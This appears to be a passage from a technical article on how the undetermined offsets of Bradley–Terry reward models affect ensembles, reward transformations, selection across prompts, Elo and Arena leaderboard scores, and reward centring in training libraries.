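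Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, the best policy would produce A about 1.55 times as often as C, although people chose A over C only 1.04 times as often as C over A. Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change this error.

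## Training experiments on reward models with undetermined offsets

A trained reward model outputs a number for every response, so its rewards for each prompt have a definite level, or offset, even though comparisons within prompts don't determine it. Researchers have tested how much these offsets matter by holding them near zero, subtracting them, and training them on other data.

### Ensembles of reward models

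In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles of reward models. Developers combine the scores of the models in an ensemble in the hope that their errors differ. For each task and model size, the researchers pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models.

These models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. The 25 largest models for summarising Reddit posts agreed with annotators in 71.4% of held-out comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Offsets cannot explain this disagreement, because they never change which response to a prompt scores highest.

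Offsets do matter when a developer takes the median or minimum of several models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss for each triple,

$$\eta\,[r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 add up to 22.5, so their penalty is about $506\eta$. Rewards of 0.75 and −0.75 have the same difference and no penalty.

If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the penalty fixes the offset without affecting the difference. The difference can therefore still grow without limit, which a squared penalty on each reward would prevent. If annotators compare all three pairs among three responses, the three pairwise sums can all be zero only when every reward is zero, so the penalty also shrinks the differences slightly.

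The penalty pulls the average reward of each pair towards zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are poor. This makes the members of an ensemble comparable with one another, but their scores still don't show which prompts have good responses.

When the researchers used the largest models to pick the best of several summaries, a single reward model's choices beat summaries from the reference policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining reached 90%. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which doesn't require equal offsets. Taking the minimum score, which does require equal offsets, generally gave worse results than the other ways of combining scores. These comparisons varied the ensemble but not the penalty, so they don't measure how much harm unequal offsets would have done.

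Ensembles also failed to correct errors that all their members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later researchers looked for ensembles that use fewer computing resources, for example by giving one network several outputs or by averaging the parameters of several models.

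### Subtracting a reference before a transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the reward with

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid gives the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to the reference response. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy is the one we would get by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the responses that win this comparison.

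The transformation adds little reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose two responses beat the reference response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds of producing the second rather than the first by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by only 1.01.

The transformation needs the subtraction because it isn't linear. The two responses to prompt A have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference response has a reward of 1.0. The table shows the difference between the two responses when we add the same offset to all three rewards.

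| Offset added | Raw difference | Difference after log-sigmoid alone | Difference after subtraction and log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| +10 | 1.5 | 0.00002 | 0.66 |

Without the subtraction, an offset that the data cannot determine decides whether the policy learns a lot from this prompt or almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from HH-RLHF. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the reference policy and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference value. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations of "I can't answer that". At every level of KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than policies trained on the raw reward, according to each of two separate language-model evaluators.

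They also tried each step alone on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference value without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as Lemma 2 predicts for the best policy. The subtraction might still have made training less noisy, but PPO normally subtracts its own estimate of the expected reward, which may have left little to gain. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction gave worse results than the raw reward.

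Wang and colleagues mention two possible causes of that failure. The offsets may vary arbitrarily between prompts, or zero may be too high or too low a reference value for most prompts. Subtracting one well-chosen constant from all rewards would help distinguish these explanations, because it would correct the general level but not the variation between prompts.

The same subtraction lets us combine reward models without depending on their offsets. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references with probability 0.9 each. If the two judgments are independent, it beats both with probability 0.81. A response that beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99 beats both with probability 0.45. The raw rewards of the two responses have equal sums, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced response, which is 1.8 times as likely to beat both references.

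### Comparing answers to different questions

In these methods the developer chooses the zero point. With comparisons across prompts, the data could instead determine how the offsets of different prompts relate. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons because they expect annotators to make fewer mistakes.

They assume that an annotator is more likely to choose the better response when the reward difference is larger. Two responses to the same prompt differ in reward only because the language model's responses vary. Two responses to different prompts also differ because some prompts receive better responses on average. Suppose that rewards within a prompt and the prompts' average rewards are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average size of the reward difference is then 1.13 within a prompt and 1.60 across prompts. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model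 would choose the better response about 72% of the time within a prompt and 78% across prompts.

Sun and colleagues prove that expected accuracy is at least as high across prompts as within a prompt if rewards within each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and accuracy rises with the reward difference at a diminishing rate.

Their experiments took more than 12,000 training runs. They used three language models and a fine-tuned version of each to generate responses to prompts from the two parts of HH-RLHF. In place of human annotators, they used an existing reward model, which they call the golden model. If its scores for two responses differed by $\Delta$, they labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ here controls the accuracy of the labels. Varying $\beta$ gave error rates between 5% and 38%.

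The researchers trained reward models on up to 40,000 of these labels. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the golden model scored the pick. With 40,000 labels and $\beta = 1$, labels from random pairs across prompts led to better picks than labels from pairs within a prompt. This held for all six language models and three kinds of reward model, and in further tests with two other data sets. Sun and colleagues show the gains in charts but don't state their sizes.

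To find the cause, they had the golden model rank ten responses to each prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, comparisons within prompts often produced reward models of little use, and comparisons across prompts helped a lot. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage of comparing across prompts mostly disappeared. So the benefit seems to come from larger reward differences, which a developer could also get by choosing more varied responses to the same prompt.

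The runs also tested the classifiers that Sun and colleagues propose as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. The classifiers generally led to better picks, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

Offsets don't affect the choice among 500 responses to one prompt, so none of these results shows that the trained models learned the right ones. The labels for comparisons across prompts also depend on the golden model's own offsets, which are arbitrary too if its developers trained it only on comparisons within prompts.

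People might not be able to provide such labels reliably. Someone comparing a poem with a recipe could judge them by which is the better example of its kind, which is more useful, or which answers the more interesting question, and each criterion would give different offsets. A developer would have to state one, and annotators would have to apply it to very different material.

The theorem also assumes that only the size of the reward difference affects accuracy. The experiments on human choice suggest that people find similar options easier to compare, and two answers to the same question usually have more in common than answers to different questions. If annotators were half as sensitive to reward differences across prompts as within them, their accuracy across prompts in the example with normal distributions would be about 67%, below the 72% they achieve within a prompt. A model that assumed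 one slope for all comparisons would then also fit gaps between prompts at half their true size.

### Separating the prompt part from the response part

Ratings on a fixed scale are another possible source of offsets. In HelpSteer, a data set in which annotators rate the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4, differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variation in ratings, but they account for almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. So ratings don't always contain much information about a prompt's offset.

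Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used such ratings to train the two parts of a reward separately. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses, and write $e_j$ for the reward of response $j$ minus its human rating. The usual squared error splits into

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^2,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error for the prompt. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and rewards of 3.0 and 1.5, the errors are −1.0 and −0.5. The first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.5625. Adding 0.75 to both rewards removes the second term and leaves the first as it was, so the first term measures errors in the reward differences and the second measures the error in the level.

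The researchers trained three versions of each network on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. The first version used both terms. The second also used both, but replaced each prompt's average rating with that of a different prompt. The third used only the first term, which leaves the offset undetermined, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. They then scored the responses to 1,123 new prompts, pooled them, and kept the highest-scoring 30%. The table shows how much higher the kept responses' average rating was with the correct averages, and how often two of the versions correctly ranked responses to the same prompt.

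| Network size | Gain over wrong averages | Gain over no averages | Ranking accuracy, correct averages | Ranking accuracy, no averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.122 | 0.095 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.111 | 0.118 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

Training on the correct averages improved the selection with every random seed, at both sizes. The version trained without averages was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt but selected worse responses from the pool. Someone choosing between the models with a test that only compares responses to the same prompt would therefore have picked the wrong one for this task.

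A second experiment used pairs from HelpSteer2 for training and included an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At the larger size, the responses kept with correct averages were rated 0.18 higher than those kept by the Bradley–Terry model. The offset may not explain the whole gap, because the Bradley–Terry model learned only from which response was better, while the other model learned from the ratings themselves.

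Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also examined the offsets of six existing reward models. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve extra responses and subtracted the average score of these from the score of each original response. This cannot change any ranking within a prompt. They again kept the top 30% of the pool, or 454 responses.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Change in average rating |
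|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 38% | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.07 |

For the first model, the responses that entered the selection had an average rating of 2.65, and those they replaced averaged 3.31. Replacing half the selection therefore lowered its average rating by about 0.33.

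The results for the first three models are surprising, since comparisons within prompts don't determine a prompt's level. Before the subtraction, the six models' selections had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. A likely explanation is that the networks' shared weights also capture some real differences between prompts, as in the earlier example of answers with worked examples. Subtracting a prompt's average removes these differences along with any arbitrary offset. In these models, the real differences seem to have mattered more than the offsets, although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee this.

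The researchers also tried to improve on the raw scores by weighting the prompt's average score and the response's deviation from it separately. They fitted the weights on half of the prompts. On the other half, the average rating of the selection changed by between −0.011 and +0.018, so the separate weights brought no clear benefit.

In a test where a program can check whether responses follow the instructions, subtracting the average lowered the selection's success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. But a selection with a higher success rate or rating isn't necessarily better training data. Selecting by raw score may favour easy prompts, which most responses answer well, and a developer may want to keep difficult ones too.

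### Reading scores as probabilities of outcomes

Offsets are not the only obstacle to using the output of Bradley–Terry training for other purposes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied a language model that predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a cube past another object. The model gives each of twelve possible outcomes a probability. In training, a judge sees two of these outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. The loss is minus the logarithm of

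$$\frac{p(w)}{p(w) + p(l)},$$

where $p(w)$ and $p(l)$ are the model's probabilities for the winner and the loser. The probabilities serve as the strengths, and because they must add up to 1, they have no free offset.

They can still be wrong. Suppose a cube ends up on the left 50% of the time, on the right 50% of the time, and never in the middle. If the judge compares left with middle, left wins when the cube went left, and middle wins when it went right, because middle is closer to right. Each wins half the time. The same is true of the other two pairs, so Bradley–Terry training gives all three outcomes a probability of 1/3.

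The comparisons contain enough information to avoid this error if the judge's rule is known. Left beats middle only when the cube goes left, so a win rate of one half means that left has a probability of 0.5. Right also has a probability of 0.5 by the same reasoning, so middle has a probability of 0. Bradley–Terry would be correct for a judge who instead picked whichever of the two outcomes had occurred and skipped the comparison if neither had.

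Shi and colleagues simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew the exact frequency of every outcome. They started with an already accurate model and trained it on 64 comparisons for each situation, using two sets of simulated feedback. They trained one version with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with a loss that included the judge's rule. They then used each model to reject any push for which it predicted a more than 23% chance of a hazard, such as hitting the other object.

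| | Before feedback | Bradley–Terry loss | Loss with the judge's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to outcomes that never occurred | 0.8% | 39.0% and 43.1% | 0.5% and 0.6% |
| Situations in which the model wrongly rejected the push | 1.7% | 12.8% and 13.2% | 1.7% and 1.5% |

More comparisons didn't correct the error. Before training, Shi and colleagues had calculated that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss would give 37.9% of the probability to outcomes that never occurred. The trained models came close to this figure with 64 comparisons per situation and stayed close with 1,024.

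The best fit reflects how often an outcome wins comparisons, much like the Borda count in Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem. But its ranking of outcomes differed from the Borda count's in 107 of the 153 situations where a hazard was possible but not certain, because the judge saw some outcomes more often than others.

The effect on the model's decisions depended on which outcomes gained probability. Some of the twelve outcomes were physically impossible and counted as hazards, so the extra probability on them made the model too cautious. When these were removed, the Bradley–Terry version still gave about 29 percentage points more probability to outcomes that never occurred, but its decisions were only slightly worse. Choosing a new threshold for rejecting pushes also removed most of the harm, but this required the true frequencies, which a developer who relies on comparisons usually doesn't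 have.

The experiment used one simulated task, one small language model and one judge. The explanation for the error applies more widely. The best fit depends only on the true frequencies, the judge's rule and how often the judge sees each pair, so a larger model that minimised the same loss would have the same error.

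## How rating systems and training pipelines set the zero point

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a scale, so anyone who publishes ratings or trains a policy on rewards has to choose one or accept whatever the fitting method produces. Chess organisers, operators of language model leaderboards and developers of reward models have each adopted conventions for this.

### Elo points in chess

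Elo's formula gives the expected score of player A, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. If the players' ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, it is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Since $10 = \exp(\ln 10)$, we can rewrite this as

$$E_A = \sigma\left(\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_A - R_B)\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. The reward difference is the rating difference times $\ln 10/400$, so a reward $r$ corresponds to a rating of

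$$R = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,r + K \approx 173.7\,r + K.$$

One unit of reward is therefore about 174 Elo points. The two responses to prompt A, whose rewards differ by 1.5, would be 261 points apart, and Elo's formula gives the stronger one an expected score of 0.818, as before.

The constant $K$ cancels in every prediction. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* applies the conversion to competitive climbing. It calls $K$ arbitrary and suggests choosing it so that the average competitor has a rating of 2000.

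On the scale of 400, according to a user's post on the chess website Lichess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 10 points for every 1 the opponent scores, or 91% of the points. With a 200-point lead, the ratio is about 3 to 1. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, times a constant. In the post's example, a player rated 1683 has an expected score of 43% against one rated 1732. If the lower-rated player wins and the constant is 20 for both, the winner gains 11.4 points and the opponent loses the same amount.

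The Elo update is a gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, so games between players with the same K-factor never change the average rating. The average depends on newcomers' starting ratings and on who leaves.

### Players who never meet

Suppose two chess clubs never play each other. The first has members rated 1700 and 1500, and the second has members rated 1600 and 1400. In each club, the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76. Adding 300 to every rating in the second club doesn't change that, but it lowers the expected score of the first club's best player against the second club's best player from 0.64 to 0.24. We can't tell which figure is right from games played within the clubs.

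Matches between the clubs would determine the offset between their ratings. If the two best players met many times and each scored half the points, their ratings should be equal, so all of the second club's original ratings should rise by 100 relative to the first club's.

A response belongs to one prompt, so it cannot link that prompt to another the way a chess player links two clubs by carrying a rating from one to the other.

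According to another post on Lichess, the system would still work if everyone received a million extra points, but everyone would then be a grandmaster. The grandmaster title requires a fixed rating, so it depends on the zero point even though the predictions don't. A fixed reward threshold has the same weakness, because adding a constant to every reward can change which responses pass it.

### How Arena fits its scores

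Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Its text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking.

Each vote compares two models' answers to the same prompt, so anything that makes the prompt easy or hard for both models cancels. The fit assigns ratings to models, not individual answers. Because the same models are compared on many prompts, their ratings are linked in one pool with a single free constant.

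The site originally updated its ratings after every vote, as chess does. LMSYS, which then ran the site, announced a move to a Bradley–Terry fit in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), noting that standard Elo assumes a player's performance changes over time. The fit uses all the votes together, regardless of their order.

LMSYS (2024) describes the calculation as a logistic regression. Each vote has an entry of 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. With a coefficient $\theta_m$ for each model $m$, the log-odds of a vote for the left-hand model are $\theta_{\text{left}} - \theta_{\text{right}}$, so adding the same constant to every coefficient would fit the votes equally well.

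In a later description of the method, Arena adds an optional penalty on the coefficients, partly to make the solution unique. It then multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation", to bring them into the range of chess ratings.

Adding 1000 doesn't settle the level of the scores, because the coefficients still need a zero. In some published tables of Arena scores, Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, has a score of exactly 1114 with a margin of error of zero. A score estimated from votes would have some error, so the fit evidently holds this one fixed and places the other models relative to it. In another table, Mixtral 8x7B has a score of 1052 with a margin of 6.6. Three other models with the same vote counts in both tables are also about 62 points lower in this one, so the gaps between these models hardly differ.

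### What a gap in points means

Gemini 4 Carbon topped the November 2026 text leaderboard with a score of 1,527. The Elo formula converts its lead over another model into an expected win rate.

| Opponent | Score | Points behind | Reward difference | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (second place) | 1,520 | 7 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (fifteenth place) | 1,493 | 34 | 0.20 | 55% |
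| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 1.28 | 78% |

A model can rank clearly above another and still get only slightly more than half the votes when the two are compared. Arena also reports the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

These win rates are based on the chess convention, in which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. Arena's description uses the ordinary sigmoid. Taken literally, that would make 400 points mean odds of only 2.7 to 1, and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Granite 4.1 8B 64% of the time instead of 78%. The chess convention is more likely, because a user's copy of the site's former code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and software, sets the scale to 400, the base to 10 and the starting rating to 1000.

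The scores may also come from a fit with extra terms. LMSYS added terms for differences in length, headings and lists, so that a gap between two scores describes answers of similar style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added terms in May 2026 for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation. These effects favour one answer over the other, so they don't cancel out of the score difference as a term shared by both answers does.

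Comparing scores from separate fits can be misleading. In the software category, Arena gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1,549 points, 22 more than in the overall ranking. If both fits hold Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114, Gemini leads Mixtral by 435 points in software and 413 overall. The larger lead doesn't show that Gemini is better at software than at other tasks, because Mixtral could be unusually weak at software, which would raise its competitors' scores in that category.

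The documentation for *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package LMArena uses for its leaderboards, includes a sample fit that ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124 points. The sample program specifies no reference model, so subtracting 1,124 from 1,527 would not measure progress.

Other choices do affect the gaps between scores. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to each vote between models that meet often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this keeps the scores unbiased no matter how the site pairs models. But if the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the weights help determine which scores fit best.

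Some developers set the level without a reference model. Ranking code on Hugging Face divides each strength by the geometric mean of all the strengths, which puts the average rating at a chosen centre. For three items with rewards of 2.0, 0.5 and 0, the conventions give these ratings:

| Convention | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third item at 1000 | 1347 | 1087 | 1000 |
| Average at 1000 | 1203 | 942 | 855 |
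| Second item at 1114 | 1375 | 1114 | 1027 |

The first item leads the second by 261 points in every row. If the average is fixed at 1000, adding a weak fourth item would raise the other three ratings even though their strengths had not changed.

### One constant for all prompts

In the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the reward model's loss, so before reinforcement learning they added one that gave the answers written by their human labelers an average reward of zero.

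This fixes the overall level, but the constant is the same for every prompt. A reward of 1 means 1 above the average demonstration in the whole collection. It is not necessarily above the demonstration for the same prompt, because that prompt may have its own offset.

Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, part of the documentation for the training library TRL, likewise describes subtracting a model's average score as a common way to centre its rewards. The library also offers the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues proposed for their ensembles, which is the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. A newer version of the documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, explains the reason for centring by calling the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined".

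The April 2025 version leaves the penalty off by default and recommends a weight of 0.01. Another library, EasyDeL, turns it on by default with a weight of 0.1. For rewards of 12.0 and 10.5, a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of 5.06, compared with a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.20, so training would at first mostly push both rewards down.

These settings show what the libraries' developers offer and why, but not whether centring produces a better policy. Testing that would require training policies with and without centring.

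### A correction for each prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* takes the average separately for each prompt. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is

$$r_{\text{centred}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y')],$$

where the last term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompt $x$. The guide treats TRL's penalty as an implementation of this formula, but the two work differently. The formula removes the offset of any prompt, provided that the developer can sample enough responses to estimate the average. The penalty acts on each pair in the training data and only pulls its average towards zero. On a new prompt, the offset depends on how well the network generalises.

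The table compares the two kinds of correction for prompts A and B after the earlier shifts of 10 and 20. The last column gives the standard deviation of a single training adjustment for each prompt, using the earlier example of a policy that chooses between two responses with equal probability.

| Correction | Rewards for A | Rewards for B | Standard deviation, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 and 10.5 | 19.0 and 18.2 | 5.6 and 9.3 |
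| One constant | −2.93 and −4.43 | 4.08 and 3.28 | 1.8 and 1.8 |
| Each prompt's average | 0.75 and −0.75 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0 and 0 |

One constant corrects the general level, which removes much of the noise here. But both responses to B still have higher rewards than both responses to A, only because of the arbitrary shifts. Subtracting each prompt's average removes this false order and the remaining noise. It also removes any real difference in quality between prompts, which is why it made selection across prompts worse in the experiments on offsets.

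The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in all three rows, so it does not indicate a problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove that prompt offsets can set the between-prompt share of reward variation to any value from zero up to, but not including, 100% without changing the loss. In the table, this share is 97% in the first two rows and zero in the last.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, which removes any offset the group shares. One configuration in the Hugging Face documentation samples 16 responses per prompt and scores them with rules that check accuracy and format. Those rewards have no undetermined offset, but the subtraction still reduces noise. GRPO's popularity is therefore not evidence that offsets cause trouble in practice.

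The same subtraction works when a reward combines scores from two prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores each response under its own prompt, scores a transformed version of the response under a counterpart prompt, and averages the two scores. If the prompts add offsets of 10 and 20 to their scores, every reward in the group rises by 15. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels this shift, which doesn't affect the group's standard deviation.

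The order of the steps matters when a developer also corrects for length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests dividing the reward by the length of the response, to counter reward models' tendency to score long answers higher. For example, if two responses to prompt A have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 and lengths of 100 and 200 words, dividing gives 0.02 and 0.0025, so the better response still scores higher. If the prompt's offset adds −10 to both rewards, they become −8.0 and −9.5, and dividing gives −0.08 and −0.0475, so the worse response scores higher.

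Subtracting the prompt's average reward before dividing by length gives 0.0075 and −0.00375 whatever the offset, so the better response scores higher again. The zero point still has an effect, because dividing by length brings negative rewards closer to zero, and a below-average response is therefore penalized less if it is longer.
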